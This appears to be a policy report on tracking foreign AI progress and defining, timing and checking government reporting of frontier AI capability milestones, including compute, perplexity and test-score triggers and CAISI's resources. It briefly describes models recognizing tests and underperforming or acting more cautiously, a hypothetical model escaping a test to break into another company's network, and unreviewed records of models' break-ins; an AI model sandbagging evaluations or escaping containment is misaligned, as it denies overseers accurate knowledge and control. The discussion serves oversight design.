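In the United States, several bodies track AI progress abroad. NIST lists CAISI's tasks as assessing American and adversary AI systems, the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, asks the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and two White House offices to work together on intelligence about foreign frontier projects. The director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and, since October 2026, has also helped lead the Super Intelligence Force.

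Congress also required the Pentagon, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must forecast where frontier models are heading, including toward artificial general intelligence, and assess what adversaries are doing. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the committee expires at the end of 2027.

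None of these mandates makes one official responsible for a regular estimate of foreign capabilities. CAISI, which has the best public record, had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. A committee that reports once is also poorly suited to tracking a gap that can change within six weeks.

Britain has a steadier program. Most frontier developers are foreign to the UK, so its AI Security Institute (AISI) has to track companies abroad, and it has measured models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI treats the time open-weight models lag behind the frontier as time for defenders to prepare. The lag was six to ten months for models released in most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. But AISI warns that these figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag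 of four to eight months for models in general, based on other groups' data.

China's official tracking is harder to see from outside. The nearest public equivalent is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by mostly Chinese institutions that does not represent the government's position. It uses public information to assess how well 24 countries are prepared for AI risks, excluding military uses. Fewer than 30 percent of them had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also calls on countries to make their model tests comparable and exchange information about risks, which would make it much easier for any country to track AI progress abroad.

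### Whether knowing a rival's position calms a race

A government may hurry and cut corners on safety if it learns that a rival is close behind, or feel able to slow down if it learns that the rival is far behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect.

In the model, n teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. In equilibrium, the winner's safety depends on what the teams know:

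- If no team knows any capability, even its own, s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, s = x/(1 + (n − 1)e).
- If every team knows every capability, s = d/e, where d is the winner's lead over the second team.

Safety can't go above 1, so any higher result counts as 1. For two teams, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
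|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1), capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50 percent | 78 percent | 67 percent |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information makes the race more dangerous. But much of the added danger comes from teams learning about their own capabilities, and no policy on foreign tracking will stop a developer from testing its own model. Tracking adds knowledge of rivals, which moves the teams from the third column to the fourth. That raises the risk in the first case and lowers it in the second, where losing matters less to the teams.

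The model also rests on the assumption that the smallest lead wins the race outright. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They kept the trade-off between safety and performance and the three levels of information, but varied how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In their model, more decisive races were usually more dangerous, and information about capabilities increased the danger only when a race was decisive enough.

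Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its performance raised to the power k, where k measures how decisive a lead is. A side with a 10 percent lead then wins 52 percent of the time if k is 1, 72 percent if k is 10 and 99 percent if k is 50. When k is low, cutting corners to gain a few percent is hardly worth the risk of a disaster.

So the answer depends partly on whether a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive. It might be if AI research speeds itself up enough, but probably not if competitors can copy most advances within half a year, as they have so far. Both models also assume that what the teams know is correct, but governments may race because of a mistake. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, intelligence analysts had estimated from satellite photographs that it had only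 10 to 25 launchers. That ended the scare, but the United States still went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### The US-China incident channel

Governments can also share information directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's network, for instance, the United States could use the channel to explain what had happened. Officials in Beijing might otherwise mistake the incident for a deliberate attack.

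Two countries can report AI incidents to each other and still not know what the other's models can do. The United States and the Soviet Union covered accidents and routine launches in separate agreements. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They didn't agree until 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile. An AI version of the 1988 agreement would be closer to milestone reporting between states. Compliance would be harder to check than it was for missiles, because radar can detect a launch but not a test result inside a company.

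Even the simpler kind of channel works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

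## What should count as a reportable milestone

A reporting law has to name the condition that triggers the duty to report, and a developer, an official and a judge should all be able to tell whether it has been met. There are five main candidates.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who measures it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | The developer, from its own records | Better methods produce the same ability with less compute |
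| Test score | Results on a fixed set of tasks | The developer, or outsiders with access | The best models reach the top of the scale, or testers don't try hard enough |
| Safety-framework threshold | Whether the model has an ability the framework names | The developer | The developer writes, interprets and can change the threshold |
| Research automation | AI's share of the developer's research, or its effect on the pace | The developer, sometimes with a group such as METR | Nobody has an agreed measure |
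| Marked lead | The gap between an unreleased model and the best released one | The developer | A model can be dangerous without being ahead |

### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Compute is the easiest trigger to write into law. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and nobody has to agree on what "dangerous" means. It was also a fair proxy for ability as long as bigger training runs reliably produced better models.

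In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) examines what happens when that link weakens. Compute thresholds assume that most gains come from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo uses "pretraining frontier" for the level of ability that developers can reach by scaling up this stage alone. Past that point they rely on other methods, and Caputo expects frontier AI to become a more diffuse and complex field to regulate.

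Developers had begun to make this shift by 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. The large gains in reasoning came from applying reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research judged that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, the models with the largest pretraining runs it knew of, didn't seem much better than models that used far less compute. It added that OpenAI had probably not applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively.

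The strongest evidence came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out the later stages of training. A reply in the same forum thread notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

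Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss strong models if used on its own, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, although it expects that threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress. After that, lawmakers would have to cut it again, and each cut would extend reporting to more ordinary models.

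Outsiders also have trouble checking which models exceed a compute threshold. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than nine times a threshold of 10^26. That threshold would still miss some Claude models that were at the frontier when they came out.

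### Perplexity as an alternative

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers compare how well their models predict text. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques draw on an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor.

Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss, which is the average of −ln(p) per token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gave four such tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the loss is −ln(0.01)/4, or 1.15. Perplexity is e^loss, here 3.16, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gives the last token a probability of 0.2, the product doubles and perplexity falls to 2.66.

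Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. In Kaplan's summary of the plan, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called a week later for agreed limits on how capable superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step. These proposals are meant to restrain development, but the same numerical limit could also trigger a report.

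Perplexity has an advantage over compute because a better training method lowers perplexity even when the number of operations stays the same. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports the capability scores below, which come from Anthropic's internal index. The losses come from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a self-published Chinese commentary on the exchange.

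| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's index, but OpenAI's figures support the objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a newsletter commentary, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An official tracking only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

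Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Limiting only pretraining would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The worry about a shift to reinforcement learning applies much less to a reporting rule, since a company that only has to send a notice has little reason to change how it trains.

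Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, with a total −ln(p) of 90. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other divides it into 80, their losses are 0.90 and 1.13. That difference is about twice the improvement from GPT-3.5, whose loss KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) puts at about 0.99, to GPT-4.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but companies would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI took its measurements on a small sample of its own internal code.

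Even a perfectly comparable figure wouldn't show what a model can do. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time gets all ten right, with a perplexity of 1.96. A model that gives the right answer 0.99 on nine questions and 0.40 on the tenth gets one wrong, yet its perplexity is only 1.11. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Perplexity could help officials follow the general pace of progress, but a hospital couldn't learn what to defend against from a notice that a model had reached 0.85.

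### Test scores and safety frameworks

A test score is much closer to what officials want to know, but it stops being a useful measure when models get too good for the test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how developers used to cite low scores as evidence that a model lacked a dangerous ability. By early 2026 the best models were nearing the top of many tests, so their scores no longer showed the limits of their abilities.

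A milestone based on a test score also needs to specify a success rate. In July's joint British and American test, Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, so whether it "can" carry out the attack depends on the success rate required. If the rule counts a single success, the result will depend on how many attempts the testers make. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99 percent chance in forty.

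Safety frameworks describe abilities in terms of harm. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological weapons. To test for this, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

Such trials are informative but rarely settle the question. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 18 of another 100 succeed with it. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to 18. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant effect, but a cautious official could point out that the model might have nearly tripled the success rate.

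Using framework thresholds would add little work for developers, because they already run these assessments. But two companies may set their thresholds at different levels, so the same notice from each would mean different things. The thresholds also mark when a developer must have strong safeguards in place, which is late for a first warning. A better trigger would be when a developer can no longer rule out that its model has the relevant capability. Several developers reached that point for biological weapons capabilities in 2025.

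### Research automation and marked leads

A trigger based on research automation would directly cover the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research, which other triggers detect only through its results. A report required when AI can do all of a company's research would come too late, because progress could speed up a great deal before then. METR found that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report left out this possibility.

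Another version of the milestone would use the speed-up itself, as Anthropic's own twofold threshold does. But the measured speed-up depends on when the analyst assumes it began. Anthropic's estimates around the release of Mythos Preview show growth on its capability index becoming 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The same data could therefore put a company above or below a twofold threshold. METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's internal evidence is another reason not to expect a single clear number.

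A marked-lead rule would require developers to report an unreleased model that is far ahead of anything the public can use. The threshold could be, for example, a lead of about 8 points on an index like Epoch AI's, which is the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The rule would cover abilities that nobody had thought to list, which no other trigger does well. However, both models would need scores on the same scale, and companies' internal indexes often include private tests.

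Lewis's objection that AI capability has no scale with equal units is much more serious for a milestone based on a developer's lead than for a fixed threshold. The lead would also shrink whenever a competitor released a better model, even if the developer's own model had not changed.

A model can also be dangerous without being ahead of its competitors. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had no marked lead over other companies' models in August, but it was important because Z.ai planned to let anyone download it. A reporting rule based only on leads would not trigger a report of that plan.

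### Five hard cases

The table shows whether each trigger would produce a report.

| Case | Training compute | Test score | Framework threshold | Research automation | Marked lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap model matches a costly one | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer has a framework | Probably not | No |
| New tools raise an old model's ability | No | If someone retests it | If someone retests it | If the tools speed up research | If testers include the tools |
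| A narrow biology model | Rarely | With a suitable biology test | If the wording covers specialist tools | No | If the comparison is within biology |
| A strong model that is never released | If the run was large enough | If the rule covers internal models | If the framework covers internal use | If staff use it for research | Yes |
| Several small gains that matter only together | No | If the test covers the whole task | Depends on the wording | If it measures the overall pace | If they build up before a release |

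Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 at a much lower cost. Officials would want to know about such a model even though the ability was not new, because many more groups can afford to build the next one.

Better tools are a common cause of unreported gains, since they can raise a model's ability without changing its weights. More computation can do the same. On the AIME, a mathematics contest, giving a model 100 times as much computation per question can raise its score from roughly 20 percent to 80. A rule that requires one test per model would miss these gains. A developer could retest when it makes a major change to the tools or to the amount of computation a model may use, since retesting after every software update would be impractical.

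Models trained mainly on biological data need their own reporting rule. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, one-hundredth of the usual threshold. Text perplexity is meaningless for a model that predicts protein sequences, and such a model would score zero on an office-work benchmark. Its developer may also be a university laboratory with no safety framework. A lower compute threshold for these models would cover most of those that might need testing, and specialists could then decide which ones to test.

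Anthropic gave a good example of an unreleased model in December, when it published charts that included three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A marked-lead rule could have required Anthropic to report it, depending on the size of the lead the law specified, but a compute rule might not have, given how little compute many Claude models use.

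Small gains on each part of a task can add up to a large gain on the whole. Suppose a network attack has three stages and a model's success rate at each rises from 50 to 70 percent. The chance of completing the whole attack rises from 12.5 to 34 percent, but a rule that requires a report only when a single skill reaches 80 percent would not apply. Testing the whole task solves most of this problem. Officials can also ask for a notice whenever the total change since the last report passes a set amount, so that a long series of minor updates doesn't go unreported.

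### Gaming and the incentive not to test

If a test result triggers the duty to report, developers have a reason to avoid testing. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a test would find a dangerous capability in its new model. A report would cost the company $5 million in delays and official attention, and the test result is worth $1 million to its engineers. Testing then has an expected cost of $1.5 million and a benefit of $1 million, so the company can expect to save $500,000 by not testing. A penalty of more than $500,000 for not testing would reverse that if officials caught every skipped test. Making reports less expensive would also help.

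A company can test its model and still get a low score by using poor prompts, leaving out useful tools, allowing too few attempts or keeping safeguards on. None of this requires lying, and an overworked team might do it by accident. The rule therefore has to specify the test conditions as well as the score that triggers a report. Outside testers who can repeat some of the work would make it riskier for a company to weaken its tests on purpose.

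A model that recognizes a test may also distort the results by acting more cautiously than it would in real use or by doing worse than it could. Officials should take a low score to mean only that the testers didn't find the ability, not that the model lacks it. If staff see a model do something in ordinary work that it failed to do in a test, that observation should count toward the milestone. Otherwise a company could know from daily experience that its model had reached the milestone and still have no duty to report it.

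### What a sound definition would need

Governments can use compute, or better still a company's total spending on AI research, to decide who has to test, because both are easy to measure and a company can't lower either by skipping an evaluation. They can then use tests of specific dangerous abilities to decide what the company has to report. A rule requiring companies to report a marked lead could cover abilities that those tests don't. Until someone finds a more reliable measure of research automation, companies should probably report figures on it regularly rather than only when it crosses a single threshold.

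For each listed ability, the definition should:

- describe the ability in terms of a whole task with real consequences
- state the success rate, the number of attempts and the help a model may receive
- require safeguards off and the best tools the developer has
- cover internal models, and old models after major upgrades
- count convincing evidence from ordinary use as well as formal tests
- treat a failure to test as a violation in its own right
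- let a technical agency replace outdated tests without waiting for a new law.

For hacking, the milestone might be completing a simulated attack like the 32-step one, without human help, in at least three of ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time on average would trigger a report in about 7 percent of such tests, and one that succeeds half the time would do so in about 95 percent. Based on the July results, the two strongest American models would have reached this milestone, but Kimi K3 would not have.

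## When milestones are reported, to whom, and how reports are checked

In the earlier example, a model enters internal use on March 1, passes a break-in test on March 20 and goes on sale on September 1. When officials learn about the test depends on what triggers the report under the law.

| When the developer must report | Date in the example | Days before the sale | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|
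| Before training | Before March 1 | More than 184 | The size of the planned model, but not what it can do |
| At first internal use | March 1 | 184 | Early test results, but not the break-in |
| Within four business days of seeing the ability | By March 26 | 159 | The model can break into a network unaided |
| Every quarter, 30 days after the quarter ends | April 30 | 124 | The same, along with the quarter's other results |
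| At release | September 1 | 0 | The same, six months after staff began using the model |

### Choosing the moment

In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary plan in which reports begin before training. A developer would tell the British government about the chips, computing power and data center it intended to use, ideally a month before training started. It would then report test results during training, a month before release, and after release. The early notice helps officials book testers and secure computers, but they can't use it to warn a hospital about specific risks because nobody knows yet which skills the model will have.

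Release is the most convenient time to report, since developers already run tests and write system cards then. But companies are usually in a hurry to release, so safety researchers may end up rushing the reports in the weeks when their time is most valuable. By then staff have also been using the model for months, and thieves could have copied it. A rule tied to release can give the false impression that a model is harmless until a company sells it, and it would miss a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

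Moving the deadline up to first internal use would cover those models but make the rush worse. Developers constantly train and try out new versions, so engineers might have to wait for a report before each experiment. Companies would also resist disclosing products they haven't announced.

A quarterly report avoids much of this because its deadline is not tied to a launch. No product has to wait for the report, and it can cover models that the company never releases. The disadvantage is delay, which averages about 76 days and can reach about 121 with a 30-day filing period. If the model in the example had passed the test on April 2 instead of March 20, the result would not have reached officials until July 30, only 33 days before the sale.

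With quarterly reporting, officials also judge today's models partly by the results of older ones. That is reasonable if progress is steady and companies keep their safeguards strong enough for any model they might train in the next six months. If capabilities start advancing twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, that margin lasts only three months, and the reports would have to come more often.

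It makes sense to require both quarterly reports and prompt notices. Quarterly reports suit trends such as research automation, as well as any unreleased model that is well ahead of public ones and has been used internally for more than a set period. When a model shows a listed dangerous ability, the developer needs to send a notice within days, but it can be a single page stating the test, the result and who has access to the model.

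### Four designs

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo propose the simplest design in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about a recently vetoed California AI bill, but both thought the public knew too little about what companies were building. Under their proposal, the public would learn when a developer first observed a major new capability, as defined in the developer's own safety plan, but not how the developer had achieved it. The government's testing body could make the announcement without naming the company. Developers would also publish their arguments that their models were safe, but no regulator would have to approve those arguments.

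This would be a small burden on developers and wouldn't reveal their methods. But a company can rewrite its own safety plan, and anonymity wouldn't hide much when only about five companies build frontier models. And if a hospital learned from an announcement that an unnamed developer has a model that can break into networks, it would know to hurry but not what to fix.

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed sending different information to different recipients. Only the government would receive details of how a company trains its models, such as its datasets and the locations of its data centers. Information about test results, incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that submit reports of their own. This condition gives companies a reason to take part and stops others from benefiting without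 contributing. Reports to other developers could leave out the company's name, but the government would normally see it. Within government, a report on hacking might go to a cybersecurity agency and one on pathogens to a biosecurity agency.

The categories can't always be separated. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably is a safeguard, but it also makes the product better, so a company would hesitate to share it. Rivals may also hurry to copy a new dangerous capability, so it would be safer to tell the government first and let officials decide which experts and competitors need to know. Kolt and colleagues left open whether a date or a capability should trigger a report.

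*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a more detailed plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adapts the reporting system for companies listed on American stock exchanges. Those companies file quarterly accounts and report major events within four business days. Large AI developers would file quarterly figures on how much of their research AI does, and would report any material change between filings within four business days of discovering it.

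ARI wants figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used by AI working on its own and the share of that AI's output that a person reviews. Developers could add their own estimates of the hours of human work that AI replaces, but only as a supplement. They would also have to report whether human review is meaningful. An engineer who has to approve 2,000 changes in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, which is too little to judge whether a change is safe.

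The four-day deadline applies only to research automation. For hacking, biological weapons and the other risks ARI lists, each developer's safety framework would state when the company notifies the government. The government might therefore hear about the March 20 break-in sooner from one company than from another, unless the regulator used its power over minimum standards to set a common deadline. The regulator should set one, because a hacking skill can cause harm sooner than a change in research methods.

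OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint relies more on testing before release. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before going on sale. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Because release tests miss internal models, OpenAI also proposed that outside organizations certified by CAISI periodically assess powerful internal systems and progress toward recursive self-improvement.

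Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, examined the blueprint provision by provision and identified automatic permission after a missed deadline as a central weakness. The rule would protect the public least when CAISI was busiest. For example, if CAISI had two teams that each needed two weeks per model, it could finish four evaluations within a 30-day deadline. If six models arrived together, two could go on sale untested. Khan suggested replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which would still protect developers from an endless wait.

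| Design | When developers report | Who receives the information | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo | On first observing a major capability | The public | No |
| Kolt and colleagues | Left open | Government, experts and participating developers | Not part of the design |
| ARI | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change in research automation | A federal regulator, with some public summaries | In an emergency, for 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
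| OpenAI | Before release, with periodic assessments | CAISI, with evaluation findings made public | No |

None of the four is complete for reporting a dangerous capability. Ball and Kokotajlo chose the best time to report, when the capability is first observed, but the wrong first audience. ARI has the best reporting process but applies its fixed deadline to only one kind of milestone. A confidential notice within four business days of first observing any listed capability would combine the better parts of both.

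### Checking the reports

A developer can mislead officials by reporting a false number, leaving out a bad result or skipping a test. Officials can catch a false number by repeating the test, if they have access to the model. They need the developer's records to find a result that was left out. A skipped test leaves no result, so officials have to compare the tests the developer ran with the ones it was supposed to run.

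ARI therefore wants government teams to test models and a separate group of examiners to inspect each company's practices, much as Federal Reserve supervisors watch the largest banks. Testers might find that a model had crossed a threshold without the company responding, while examiners might find that nobody had tested the model at all. Developers would have to keep internal records and would face penalties for failing to do so, since a company could otherwise delete an embarrassing result. They would also face penalties for knowingly false statements.

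Examiners should also read a sample of the logs. ARI's four-day reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers a change, so a company that doesn't look for changes has none to report. Anthropic, for instance, left records of its models' break-ins unread for months.

OpenAI proposes that each large developer hire an outside auditor every year. Khan points out that the company would be paying its own auditor, and that the audit would check whether the company followed its safety framework but not whether its public report was complete. A company could also redact awkward passages by calling them trade secrets. Khan proposes that companies also file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could check that the redactions were justified.

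There are also few organizations qualified to audit a frontier developer. Private auditors are most useful when the government has too many companies to inspect. Khan argues that with about five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and harder for the companies to influence. ARI would start with government examiners and add accredited private firms later if enough good ones exist. Developers would pay those firms through a fund run by the regulator, and no firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

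The Trump administration may leave more of this work to the industry. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House has an accord with six frontier developers, under which the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Such a body could write good tests, because the companies have most of the experts. But its members would all benefit from lenient standards, so a government agency should make the final decision on whether a company has reported honestly.

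Employees are often the only people who know that a test was badly run or that a manager withheld a result. Protecting them also makes fines more effective. Suppose a company would gain $20 million by delaying a report. If officials had a 10 percent chance of discovering the delay, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make delay unprofitable. If protecting employees raised that chance to 40 percent, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough.

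OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who report "severe risks", among other things, to company leaders or regulators. As Khan notes, the blueprint doesn't define the term, which could make it hard for a dismissed employee to win a case. A duty to report by a set deadline would help, because the employee could point to a test result and a missed deadline without proving how severe the risk was. Under ARI's plan, a whistleblower's disclosure could also prompt an immediate examination.

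These checks would probably catch a company that systematically lied, because too many people would know. They are less likely to catch weak testing, which only a highly skilled examiner would notice. Independently repeating a few important tests is therefore more valuable than auditing every document.

### Trade secrets and spies

Companies worry that competitors will learn their methods from the reports. A developer can report that a model completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts without describing how it trained the model. ARI would also exempt trade secrets in its filings from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. These protections seem sufficient for capability notices.

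Figures on research automation are harder to handle because they can reveal a company's strategy. ARI proposes keeping them confidential, publishing only combined statistics, and requiring public summaries only about safety, evaluation and oversight. With five companies, even a combined figure can reveal one company's number. If four companies average 20 percent and adding the fifth raises the average to 30, the fifth must be at 70 percent. The regulator may have to publish ranges or delay publication by several months.

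A leak from the government would be more serious, since one break-in could expose every developer's reports. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. A similar theft of AI reports could show a foreign state which company had the best hacking model and whose weights were worth stealing.

The best protection is to collect less information. The government can hold only the short notice, while test logs and other detailed records stay at the company, where examiners can read them. Mulani and Whittlestone would let only a small group of trusted officials see unredacted reports and would set rules in advance for passing information on. Even a short notice could attract spies, but its theft would do far less damage than the theft of the model's weights, which none of the four designs requires developers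 to hand over. Developers are already targets, so the added risk seems acceptable if the agency has secure systems before the first report arrives. Giving CAISI access to classified computing, as OpenAI's blueprint recommends, would help.

### Self-incrimination and safe harbors

A developer that reports a dangerous capability creates evidence that it knew about the danger. If criminals later use the model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers will want to use that report against the developer. American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so the main worry is incentives. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers may test less rigorously if they have to disclose the results. They suggest a safe harbor, a rule protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system.

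A safe harbor that is too broad would be worse than none, because a company could report the hacking skill on March 26, sell the model without safeguards on September 1 and then claim that its report protected it. ARI avoids this by offering no immunity for harm. It would protect companies that correct their own filing errors in good faith, and nobody would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone.

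An AI law could protect prompt reporting as American aviation rules do. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA program within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. AI companies would remain liable for what they do with the model after reporting. They would still have some reason to avoid testing, because a plaintiff could use the report against them, so the law would also have to require specified tests.

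### CAISI's staff and budget

All these arrangements need an agency that can read the reports and act on them. In the United States that would most likely be CAISI. There is no official count of its staff, but published figures suggest about 30 people or somewhat fewer. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the UK AI Security Institute at roughly 100 employees in May, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff.

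Its budget for fiscal 2026 was about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million government technology loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. ABC News gave the lower figure of $10 million in November because the loan covered only those two years. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary and overhead, so $10 million would pay for 28 of them, with nothing left for computing.

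| Annual budget for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Congressional appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Total funding, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million |
| Authorization in a House committee's bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| Needed for basic work, by IFP's estimate | $26 million |
| White House request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Needed for all its assigned work, by IFP's estimate | $84 million |

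An authorization permits spending, but Congress still has to provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports giving the center more resources, according to FedScoop.

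Receiving and studying reports costs little. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a pilot would need a policy manager and two subject experts. Five American developers filing quarterly would send 20 reports a year, and if each report took two people two weeks to study, the work would take less than two full-time employees. Checking the reports would cost much more. Keeping four examiners at each of the five developers would take 20 people and about $7 million, or 70 percent of a $10 million budget, not including the cost of testing models.

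CAISI also has problems that money wouldn't solve. Kolt and colleagues want an agency that receives reports to have secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence. CAISI has the skill, and Transformer describes its technical staff, including Paul Christiano, a former head of model alignment at OpenAI, as among the strongest in Washington. But no law obliges companies or other agencies to listen to them, and the center had little influence when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June.

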